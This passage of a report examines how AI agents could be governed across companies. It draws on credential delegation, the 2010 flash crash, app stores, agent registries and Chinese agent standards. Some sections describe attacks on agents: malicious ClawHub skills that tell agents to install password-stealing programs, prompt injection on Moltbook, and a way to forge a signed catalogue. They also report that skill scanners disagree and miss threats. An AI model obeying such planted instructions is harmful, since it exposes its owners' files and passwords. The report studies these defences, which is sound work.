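Web Bot Auth, a narrower project at the Internet Engineering Task Force, is developing a way for automated visitors to identify themselves cryptographically to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). A website could then tell which company's agent was visiting, but not necessarily which customer had sent it.

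### Agents that hire other agents

A website only has to prove its identity, but an agent also has to prove that somebody gave it permission to act, and it may pass some of that permission on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, finds that existing methods work well for one agent using several tools inside one company, but not between companies.

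Suppose a clinic allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000. The purchasing agent hires a price-comparison agent, which may only request quotes, and the price-comparison agent hires a translator. A distributor at the end of this chain needs to verify every step back to the clinic and confirm that no agent passed on more permission than it had.

South and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In one, each agent asks a central server for a new, narrower credential, which makes permission easier to withdraw but adds a delay at every step. In the other, an agent narrows the credential itself without contacting the issuer. This suits agents from many owners. But if the clinic cancels the purchasing agent's permission, the distributor has no clear and immediate way to learn that the copies further down the chain are invalid too. South and colleagues call revocation a "largely unsolved"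 problem.

Shortening credential lifetimes, as the web does, helps less with agents. An agent that acts twice a second can take 7,200 actions on a credential that lasts one hour. South and colleagues suggest limiting the number of actions instead, so that a credential good for 20 actions limits the damage to those 20, however fast the agent is. But if the agent deals with several companies, somebody has to keep a shared count, which brings back part of the central server.

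Newer designs allow more selective withdrawal of permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, VERA, that treats permissions as a network. If two clinics hired the same price-comparison agent, one could withdraw its permission without cutting off the other. Such designs need a common record of who delegated what to whom. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed credential format carries a delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), platforms also use incompatible methods to issue and revoke credentials, which makes auditing difficult.

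### A genuine certificate on a dishonest site

A certificate proves identity, not good conduct. The ordinary kind proves only that a site's operator controls its web address, so a fraudster who registers an address resembling a bank's can get one too. By March 2017 Let's Encrypt had issued more than 15,000 certificates for addresses containing the word "PayPal". The SSL Store, which sells certificates from rival authorities, estimated from a sample that nearly all of these certificates belonged to sites built to steal passwords. Let's Encrypt had already argued that certificate authorities are badly placed to police what websites do.

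South and colleagues accept that an agent's behaviour matters as well as its identity, and propose that credentials also record its underlying model, version and capabilities. That would help a distributor refuse a version with a known fault, but the distributor still couldn't tell how the agent would act with a particular counterparty, because the same version can behave well with one company's software and badly with another's.

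Identity still helps an injured party find whoever is responsible, but valid certificates for all three companies would not have prevented the glove order.

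## Stock exchanges with automated traders: who can stop the whole market

American stock exchanges know who is responsible for each order because orders reach them through registered brokers. Their harder problem is stopping a chain of trades between automated programs before it does serious damage. On 6 May 2010, such a chain caused a leading share index to fall 5.5% in five minutes, and the exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in a share whose price was collapsing.

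### Many exchanges under one regulator

A company lists its shares on one exchange, but investors can trade them on many others. The federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1% of the trading in its listed shares in January 2005 and only 25.1% in October 2009. Each exchange runs a matching engine, a program that pairs buyers' orders with sellers'. Many of the orders come from independent firms' programs, which compare prices across exchanges. One order can set off trades in other shares on other exchanges within milliseconds.

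The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) lists 26 stock and options exchanges, although four companies run 21 of them. Each exchange must police its own members, and an industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), polices brokers. The SEC supervises them all. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now, have a separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

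### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC spent nearly five months reconstructing the crash. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), it began in the market for the E-mini, a future that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 14:32 an asset manager started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against falling prices. Its program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

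High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of these contracts at first. They rarely hold much for long, so they were soon selling to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

This made the asset manager's program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000 a minute, the program would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyer had arrived. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken the asset manager more than five hours.

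At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically paused the E-mini for five seconds. Its price stopped falling and began to recover.

In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her Senate testimony as the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was 3.9% below the previous day's close at 14:42 on May 6. Five minutes later it had lost another 573 points and was down 9.16%. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

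Some shares fell much further because many trading firms had stopped buying. An investor who places a "market order" accepts the best price available, however bad. Some firms had left offers to buy at a penny, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real offers ran out, market orders went to these. One share opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 14:40 and 15:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. This affected 326 securities. Investors whose sales were cancelled got their shares back, but a sale at 59% below the earlier price stood. The cancellations also penalised people who had bought when almost nobody else would.

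### When only one exchange slows down

The NYSE had its own safeguard. When a share's price moved too far, the exchange switched that share from automatic trading to a slower auction so that a dealer could look for more buyers. Other exchanges kept trading it as normal.

Schapiro reported that some people thought the slowdown had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The first effect could occur if, for example, buyers on the NYSE wanted 8,000 shares at around $40 and buyers elsewhere wanted 2,000. If the NYSE slowed down, an order to sell 5,000 shares might go to the other exchanges, where 2,000 would sell at around $40 and the rest at lower prices, down to the penny offers.

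Exchanges can also cut one another off. Just before the steepest fall, two Nasdaq exchanges decided that NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, was responding too slowly, and they stopped taking its prices into account. NYSE Arca denied having a fault that justified this. It was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares. These funds made up about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades, but Schapiro did not claim that the cut-off was the reason.

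A circuit breaker for the whole market existed, but it required a fall of at least 10%. After 14:30, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, defended its market and the asset manager, saying that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading while the program was selling. The 9% figure is weak evidence, because the asset manager had set the program to target that share of trading, and it would have stayed near the target whether or not it was causing a crash. The total volume also includes contracts that fast traders bought and resold within seconds, whereas the asset manager only sold.

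In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, thought the crash had no single cause. He wrote that traders were nervous and buyers scarce before the large sale, and that traders then spread the shock to other exchanges within minutes. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of misleading other traders by placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel. They said he did this on the day of the crash and on many other days. He pleaded guilty the next year, but his plea does not establish how much he contributed to the crash.

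The exchanges could not determine the cause themselves. Leibowitz (2010), testifying for the NYSE, said that an exchange has data only on trades sent to it or executed on it. But the futures exchange did not need to know the cause to pause the E-mini. This suggests that a body can halt a dangerous interaction it cannot explain, as long as it can recognise the symptoms.

### Halts that bind every exchange

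On the Monday after the crash, Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and FINRA. They proposed common rules within two weeks, and the SEC approved a trial in June. Under the rule NYSE Arca (2010) filed, the exchange that listed a share would pause trading in it if its price moved 10% in five minutes, and the other exchanges would then do the same.

That rule took effect only after a bad trade had happened. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, which aims to prevent the trade. The exchanges introduced it in 2013, and it works as follows:

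1. A shared data service calculates a share's average price over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually 5% either way for large companies and wider for many others. A share that has averaged $50 might have a band from $47.50 to $52.50.
3. No exchange or other trading venue may trade the share outside the band.
4. If orders remain stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes.
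5. The listing exchange then holds an auction to find a price at which trading can resume.

The SEC also approved new circuit breakers for the whole market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, but neither threshold applies after 15:25. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The CME halts its share-index futures at the same time, since traders could otherwise move their selling there. These circuit breakers stopped the market four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

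### 24 August 2015

The new rules had their first serious test in 2015, according to *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the asset manager BlackRock (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015). Worries about China's economy had pushed down share prices around the world. In the first 15 minutes of trading on 24 August, shares in more than 20% of S&P 500 companies and more than 40% of those in the Nasdaq-100, another index of large companies, fell at least 10% below their previous close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*.

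The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to stop the whole market. Exchanges halted individual securities 1,278 times, and The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that they halted 327 exchange-traded products. More than 80% of the halts involved such products, according to an SEC official cited in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

These products suffered most because their prices depend on other prices. A fund that owns shares in 100 companies should be worth about as much as those shares. If the fund's price falls below that value, traders can buy the fund and sell the companies' shares, which pushes the two prices back together. But if shares in 20 of the companies have not opened for trading or are halted, traders cannot be sure what the fund is worth and cannot sell those shares. They may then stop buying the fund, so its price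 falls further and triggers a halt in the fund too.

Trading in a fund of less volatile S&P 500 companies, for example, halted 35 seconds after the market opened. It resumed at 9:36 and halted again 15 seconds later, then resumed at 9:42 and halted a third time after another 15 seconds. Like the relays in the 2003 blackout, each halt worked as its designers intended, but together the halts kept traders from getting the information they needed to restore normal prices.

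Critics wanted fewer halts. The opposite remedy, keeping a security closed until someone found out why it kept triggering halts, would lengthen the time investors could not sell. National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016), a law firm's summary of the SEC staff's study, also notes that exchanges lacked a uniform approach.

One such gap was in how trading restarted. If the listing exchange had not reopened a security within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it without a price from the main auction. The exchanges later changed this rule so that they normally all wait for the listing exchange. Exchanges that halt trading together therefore also need a shared rule for restarting it. The 2015 failures were still limited. Novick and colleagues at BlackRock note that the market worked for most of the day despite record trading, although BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds and had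 an interest in reassuring investors.

### Fourteen years to build a common record

The other main remedy was a shared record of every order and trade. In 2010 investigators had to combine records that the exchanges kept in different ways, covering an afternoon when more than 17 million share trades took place in a single hour. Some of the records shared no field linking an order on one exchange to its continuation on another. The glove order had the same problem, because the messaging tool gave each resend a new reference number.

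Schapiro hoped the new system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, would provide most of the necessary data in real time. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design it. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported in July 2024 that the system was complete. Firms report their data by the following morning, so regulators can use it to investigate a crash but not to stop one. It also covers only shares and options, although the 2010 crash began in futures.

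| | Estimate in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | Over $248 million in the first 2025 budget; about $156 million in the 2026 budget |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

Much of the overspending seems to come from the volume of data. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives a cost per record of less than half the original estimate. The exchanges often passed their costs on to brokers, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

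The large trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group challenged the funding plan in court and won in July 2025. The court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could study the economic effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Brokers also objected to the collection of personal data, and *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from their trade association SIFMA, criticised "insular decision making". SIFMA represents firms that want to pay less, but the exchanges did control a budget that others largely paid for.

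The SEC has since scaled back the system. Over several years it let the exchanges stop collecting names, addresses and other personal details, so regulators still rely on an older system to identify the people behind some trades. In March 2026 it approved shorter data storage and less processing, which would save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

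In November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system and pay its costs with money from Congress. It blamed some of the difficulties on the system's "decentralized governance structure". The change is not final. In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that a transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Direct control would end the exchanges' power over the budget, but the record would then depend on what Congress is willing to spend.

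The exchanges agreed within weeks on trading halts, which cost them little and protected their own business. They argued for more than a decade over the audit trail, which was expensive and mainly helped regulators.

### What had to be common, and what did not

| Function | Who performs it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | The listing exchange or a shared formula triggers them, and every venue must obey | Orders would otherwise move to a venue that is still open |
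| Records | All exchanges and brokers report to one database | No exchange can see a chain of trades that crosses several |
| Listing | Each exchange chooses which companies to list | A company can list on one exchange and trade on the others |
| Matching | Each exchange runs its own engine | Exchanges compete, and others can continue if one breaks down |
| Supervision of members | Each exchange and FINRA | Supervisors can deal with a member's conduct without stopping the market |

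The SEC approves the rules for trading halts, but several listing exchanges each decide when to pause the shares they list. All of them must obey one another's halts. A polycentric arrangement can therefore stop the whole market, provided that somebody can make every venue take part.

Regulators can stop trading by instructing a limited number of known companies, because all orders pass through them. Only registered brokers have direct access to the exchanges, and since 2010 the SEC has required them to check orders before sending them. A trade also needs a venue or broker to execute it.

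Agents on the open internet have no such gate. Two agents can make a deal by exchanging messages directly, without a broker or a matching engine, and a self-hosted agent needs no platform's permission to run. In the glove order, the messaging tool was a gate only until the companies switched to email. Nobody has yet solved the problem of halting agents across platforms.

Deciding when to halt AI agents, and what to do next, would also be harder than it is for share trading. Exchanges can monitor the price of every share, but a dangerous interaction between agents may not produce any unusual number to detect. A pause in share trading leaves investors with the shares and money they already have, whereas halting a purchasing agent after it has cancelled one supplier's contract and before it has signed the next may leave the clinics it buys for without gloves.

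## App stores, skill marketplaces and agent registries

Regulators can stop share trading because every trade passes through a point where it can be blocked. Apple created a similar point of control for phone software when it opened the App Store in 2008, and for most of the years since, iPhone owners could get ordinary apps nowhere else. Companies and volunteers now run stores and registries for AI agents and their tools, but they check much less than Apple does before they list something.

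### Apple's App Store

A developer pays Apple $99 a year and submits every app and update for review. Software scans the app for malware, and a person checks it against Apple's rules. Apple can later remove an app from the store. It also takes up to 30% of digital sales made inside apps and sells music, games and video subscriptions that compete with the apps it reviews.

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to its game *Fortnite*, and Apple removed the game within hours. Epic sued, and the 2021 trial gave outsiders a rare view of how Apple reviewed apps. The head of Apple's fraud engineering team had privately compared App Review to bringing "a plastic butter knife to a gun fight". An Apple manager testified that about 500 reviewers handled some 100,000 submissions a week, or about 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week.

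The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, still accepted Apple's security defence. Apple argued that human reviewers catch scams and privacy abuses that software misses, and that users would lose this protection if they could install apps from anywhere. She found that security was a legitimate reason for a single store, and that Epic had not proved a more open system would protect users equally well. An appeals court largely agreed in 2023.

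The judge was more critical of the fees. She found that the store's operating margin was above 75%, a figure Apple disputed. She ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In 2024 Apple responded by charging a fee of up to 27% on purchases made through links to those other payment options, and by adding warning screens that discouraged people from following the links. In April 2025 she ruled that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order. An appeals court later upheld that ruling but said that Apple could seek some fee.

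European decisions support the same conclusion. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under ordinary competition law for stopping music-streaming apps, which compete with Apple's own music service, from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple another €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms, for similar restrictions on all kinds of apps. Apple appealed against both fines.

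Apple's control over iPhone apps gave users some protection, but Apple also used it to protect its own revenue. The Digital Markets Act tries to separate these two uses. Since March 2024, Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the European Union. It still checks every app for malware and other serious threats, but the other stores set their own rules on content and price. Apple says this exposes users to more fraud and harmful content. The law lets Apple keep security measures that are necessary and proportionate, but whether a particular measure qualifies is open to dispute.

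### Who can list an agent, and who can remove it

No registry for agents has a gate like Apple's. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five designs:

- The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.
- An agent card is a file in which an agent's owner describes what the agent does and how to contact it. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents.
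- AGNTCY is a directory spread across many operators' computers.
- Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory of the agents inside one organisation.
- The NANDA index points to agents and registries run by many organisations, and holds little information itself.

| Design | Who can list an agent or tool | What somebody verifies | Who can delist it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Anyone with an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site | That the publisher controls the account or web domain in the listing's name | The registry's maintainers |
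| A2A agent cards | Anyone with a website | Which website the card came from | The website's owner |
| AGNTCY | Anyone whom a participating operator accepts | Who signed a record, and that nobody has altered it | Each operator, on its own computers |
| Entra Agent ID | The organisation; agents built with certain Microsoft tools appear automatically | The agent's identity, through the organisation's existing login system | The organisation's administrators |
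| NANDA index | Any organisation, directly or through its own registry | Signed claims about the agent, such as audit results | Each registry, for its own entries; whoever signed a claim can revoke it |

The last column is partly inferred from how the designs work, because Singh and colleagues say little about removal. Several of them also build NANDA or AGNTCY, and they end their paper by inviting others to help deploy both. Their statement that NANDA can revoke a claim in under a second describes the design, not a test result.

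Only Entra gives one body full control over the list, which is possible because it covers a single organisation's agents. In the other four, nobody can remove an agent from the whole ecosystem. None of the five requires a test of how an agent behaves with other companies' agents, so the agents and the messaging tool in the glove order could have been listed in any of them.

The MCP Registry's maintainers deliberately limit their own role. The registry's *Moderation Policy* says they will not remove servers for being buggy, duplicating others, containing adult content or even having security vulnerabilities. They can remove spam and malicious servers by hand, but they leave code scanning to others. They expect other organisations to copy the list into "subregistries" with stricter rules.

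When the maintainers of the MCP Registry delete a server, its description stays available with the status "deleted". Each subregistry decides whether to drop the entry, so agents can still find the server through any subregistry that keeps it. A publisher who disagrees with a deletion can appeal on the project's public GitHub page, though the appeal seems to go to the people who made the decision. Certificate authorities have no such appeal when a browser maker drops them. MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) describes the registry as a preview whose data may be reset.

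### Searching for agents instead of registering them

The largest addition to these designs in 2026 was the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD). Three authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, published a first draft on 28 May, according to API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*. Eleven organisations contributed to the draft, but it had no foundation, charter or working groups behind it. Its data format came from a working group at the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s open standard for AI agents to discover and verify tools*. A revised version, still marked as a proposal, followed on 26 August.

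ARD works much like web search:

1. An owner publishes a catalogue of its agents and tools on its own website.
2. Discovery services collect and index these catalogues.
3. An agent that needs a tool sends a description of the task to a discovery service.
4. The service returns a ranked list, and it may refer the agent to other services.

The *ARD Specification* explains that agents currently need each tool installed in advance, and that a language model cannot read descriptions of thousands of tools every time it chooses one. A discovery service can also use information that a description lacks, such as who published the tool and how others use it.

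Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, told InfoQ (2026) that she expects many discovery services that differ in what they index and how they rank it, and that the aim "isn't a single global catalog". She says ARD does not replace governance or an organisation's own decisions about trust.

A catalogue can be signed, but specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that checking the signature may be circular. If a medical distributor keeps both its catalogue and the key for verifying the signature on its website, an intruder who controls the site can alter the catalogue, sign it again and replace the key, and the check will still succeed. To prevent this, the distributor has to keep the key somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

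Under ARD, nobody has to approve an agent before its owner publishes it, so control shifts to the discovery services. A service could rank its operator's own tools first, and few users would find a tool on the tenth page of results. Some companies behind the standard could do this because they both sell agents and run discovery services. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face have already built discovery services. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* promotes the company's Agent Registry, which can restrict the outside services that a business customer's agents contact.

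ARD is therefore polycentric by design. Whether it stays polycentric in practice depends on whether the makers of popular agents let users choose a discovery service or preset their own, as phone makers preset search engines.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub shows what can happen when a registry is open and its operator checks nothing in advance. It distributes skills for OpenClaw agents, which people run on their own machines. A skill is mostly a page of instructions telling an agent how to do something, such as summarise a video or track a share price. OpenClaw follows these instructions with whatever access its owner has given it, which may include email, files and passwords.

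In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities, and according to *SoK* (2026), it did not scan their uploads either. Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. Many of these malicious skills came with professional-looking instructions to first install an extra program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

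The security company Koi exposed the campaign on 1 February. Its report *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a human researcher validated it. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, although their share had fallen from about 12% to 8% as ClawHub grew to more than 10,700 skills.

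Other counts differ widely. Antiy, a Chinese security company, attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. Bitdefender classified about 17% of the skills it analysed as malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *SoK* gives 36.8%, so far above the others that it may include skills that are merely insecure. At the low end, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but its researchers did not have time to examine everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted copies of the same skill separately, which other researchers may not have done. Most of these companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to publish high numbers. A figure of about one in ten skills being dangerous at the worst point holds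 only if the broader counts are right.

Whichever count is closest, outsiders found the campaign before ClawHub's operators dealt with it. This resembles the web's certificate failures, which outsiders also exposed.

### Three scanners that disagree

OpenClaw's first major response was to scan each skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and to repeat the scan daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet". It later added more checks, including NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner and a language model that judges, for example, whether a skill asks for more access than its purpose requires.

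*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well the three scanners worked on ClawHub, which grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. Of the 61,990 listings with a clear result from all three scanners, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

Two people with experience in software security judged 180 skills, without seeing the scanners' results, to find out which scanner was right. They marked a skill as a concern if it deserved a human review, even if it was not malicious.

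| Scanner | Share of skills of concern that it flagged | Share of acceptable skills that it also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis (fixed rules applied to a skill's files) | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

These results can be used to test the claim that overlapping monitors catch what the others miss. If the scanners' misses had been independent, all three together would have missed about 23% of the skills of concern (0.39 × 0.78 × 0.75). Judging from Xiong and Zhang's figures, the three scanners together missed about 35%, so using all three was still better than using one, but by less than if their misses had been independent. The estimates cover only 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so the rates may differ for the rest of ClawHub.

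Adding or replacing scanners did not solve the problem. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) collected scan results for about 84,000 skills and found that SkillSpector reported a high risk in 50.4% of them, while a scanner from Tencent did so in 28.0%. SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills, and users are unlikely to heed a warning that appears so often.

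Few people check the skills themselves. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, although 85% of readable skills showed signs of using sensitive powers such as running commands or reaching the internet. Apple's experience suggests that the obstacle to manual review is money, although Koi argues that such review cannot keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. The busiest month was March, which accounts for 26,229 of the skills listed in June. At Apple's pace of 12 minutes each, about 30 full-time reviewers could have read them all as they arrived, leaving aside later updates. Apple pays its reviewers from commissions and fees, whereas publishing on ClawHub is free.

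Funding review with a commission would recreate the conflict of interest that the courts found at Apple. A flat publishing fee would create a smaller conflict and make uploading hundreds of malicious copies expensive, but it would also deter hobbyists.

Outside monitoring of ClawHub also depends on access its operators control. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of skill files went offline and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments. Certificate logs are harder to withdraw, because browsers require them and several organisations run them.

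Removing a skill from ClawHub does not remove it from machines where it is already installed. Koi offers a tool that checks installed skills against its own list, but each owner has to choose to use it. Ruan cites a count of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet in 82 countries, and no registry operator can remove a skill from those installations.

### How many agents were on Moltbook?

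Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026, and many of its first members ran on OpenClaw. Within days it listed about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's main database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let software act as a particular agent, but listed only about 17,000 human owners.

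Moltbook had an average of 88 agents per owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that the network did not limit how many agents one person could register and could not tell an agent from a person using a simple program. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz described the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Later studies also found far fewer agents than the site had listed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days but only about 120,000 agent profiles. This matters wherever agents rate or vote on one another. If each agent had one vote, an owner with 88 agents would outvote 87 people with one agent each. Moltbook was open to such Sybil attacks from the start, because nothing stopped an owner from registering thousands of agents.

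Agents on Moltbook also read text from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, meaning text written so that an agent mistakes it for instructions. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who archived the site's public posts, counted 506 attempts in 72 hours, or about 2.6% of the posts they examined. The count does not measure how many agents obeyed. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which used a longer period of their archive, looked for attacks by matching text patterns, a method that can also pick up posts that merely discuss an attack.

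Moltbook had a central operator that could have verified owners, limited registrations and removed harmful posts. Instead, its security was so weak that an outsider could have taken over any account until Wiz reported the fault and the site fixed it. Advocates of polycentric governance fear this kind of failure from a single body, although carelessness rather than capture caused it here.

The evidence from Moltbook doesn't support the hope that agents will organise themselves, either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This is weak evidence against polycentric governance, because the arrangements Elinor Ostrom studied grew out of negotiations among people with something to lose, and Moltbook gave the agents' owners little reason to negotiate.

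### When AI writes the tools

The supply of tools for agents is growing much faster than the number of people who could review them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked public MCP servers, which each offer agents one or more tools. The number of tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. The share of new servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% over the same period.

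Stein looked for four kinds of evidence in each project's history: a coding agent credited as co-author, a settings file for such an agent, changes submitted by a known AI account, and a mention of an AI tool in the notes. Any one of these in a project's first month was enough.

The method misses AI help that leaves no label, so the true share is probably higher. But it does not measure how much the AI wrote, and a settings file could belong to a project that a person mostly wrote. Some of the rise may come from coding agents that automatically label their work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 69% of the servers with signs of AI help.

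AI removes a limit on the supply of tools, because a person no longer has to write each one. AI authorship does not make a tool unsafe, but a human reviewer still needs about as long to read it. If AI lets each publisher produce ten times as many tools, a registry needs ten times as many reviewers to examine them equally closely. Registry operators will probably use AI to review tools too, and will then face the disagreements and shared misses that appeared on ClawHub.

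Reviewers also have a harder job because the tools are changing. Tools that act on the world, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. A reviewer can see what a tool for sending cryptocurrency is for, but a browser tool's listing doesn't show whether it will be used to book a flight or download malware.

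Stein suggests a more modest use for public registries, as an early warning for governments. A trial of the method with the UK's financial authorities found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The authorities could learn this without having the power to admit or remove tools. But the count covers only published tools, and Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents begin to build their own tools as they need them, because those tools would not appear in any registry. Reviewers would also have no chance to check them before an agent used them.

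## Laws that designate an authority: China, the EU, the United States and California

Unlike the operator of an agent registry, a government can make joining mandatory. By late 2026 China, the European Union, the United States and California had each given a public body some role in overseeing AI agents, the models behind them or the people who audit them. Most of these bodies can compel very little so far, and none is responsible for interactions between agents with different owners.

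| | Designated body | What it can compel | Whose agents it reaches | Interactions or single products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The national standards body and the industry ministry | Nothing yet, but it plans to make identity codes mandatory | Those whose owners adopt the standard; later, perhaps every agent in China | Interactions, but mainly identity checks and formats |
| EU | The European Commission | Documents, access to models, safety measures, recalls and fines | Agents built on general-purpose models sold in the EU, through the models' makers | Mostly single models |
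| United States | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Nothing | Those whose owners adopt its guidance | Both, as subjects for future standards |
| California | The Government Operations Agency | Registration of AI auditors from 2029 | Products whose makers or users hire an auditor | One company's controls at a time |

### China: a national identity system for agents

On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China announced the country's first national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. It has seven parts, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) lists as follows:

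1. the overall architecture;
2. identity codes;
3. registration, accounts, credentials and authentication;
4. descriptions of what an agent can do;
5. how agents find one another;
6. how agents interact, in pairs or in groups;
7. how agents call outside tools.

Companies called "identity registration service providers", or possibly public bodies, will issue the identities. A provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and gives it credentials and a unique code. Agents must authenticate each other before interacting. The design also allows for suspending or revoking an identity, which would halt an agent as long as other agents refused to deal with it. Most of the registries in the previous section have no equivalent.

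The "Z" in the standard's number marks it as non-binding guidance; mandatory Chinese standards carry the letters "GB" alone. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies that follow Chinese standards, reports that the government intends to make the identity codes mandatory once pilot users have tested them. Every agent operating in China, including those from foreign companies, might then need one. The government also plans standards for auditing agents and for trading between them, but has not made clear whether those will be mandatory.

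A mandatory code could give China a gatekeeper for agents that other countries lack, because the law could require counterparties to reject any agent without a code. Whoever supervised the registration providers would then have at least as much power over agents as browser makers have over certificate authorities. The ministry does not explain who may become a provider or where an owner could appeal a suspension.

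Large companies helped write the standard. The ministry counts more than 70, led by a state institute. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, a newspaper report by Ma Aiping that counts eight documents instead of seven, names Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur among the drafters. Inspur, which was also one of the first pilot users, said it had turned its own experience into clauses of the standard. If drafters supply most of the pilot results, the government may not hear about difficulties that affect smaller owners, such as people who run an agent at home.

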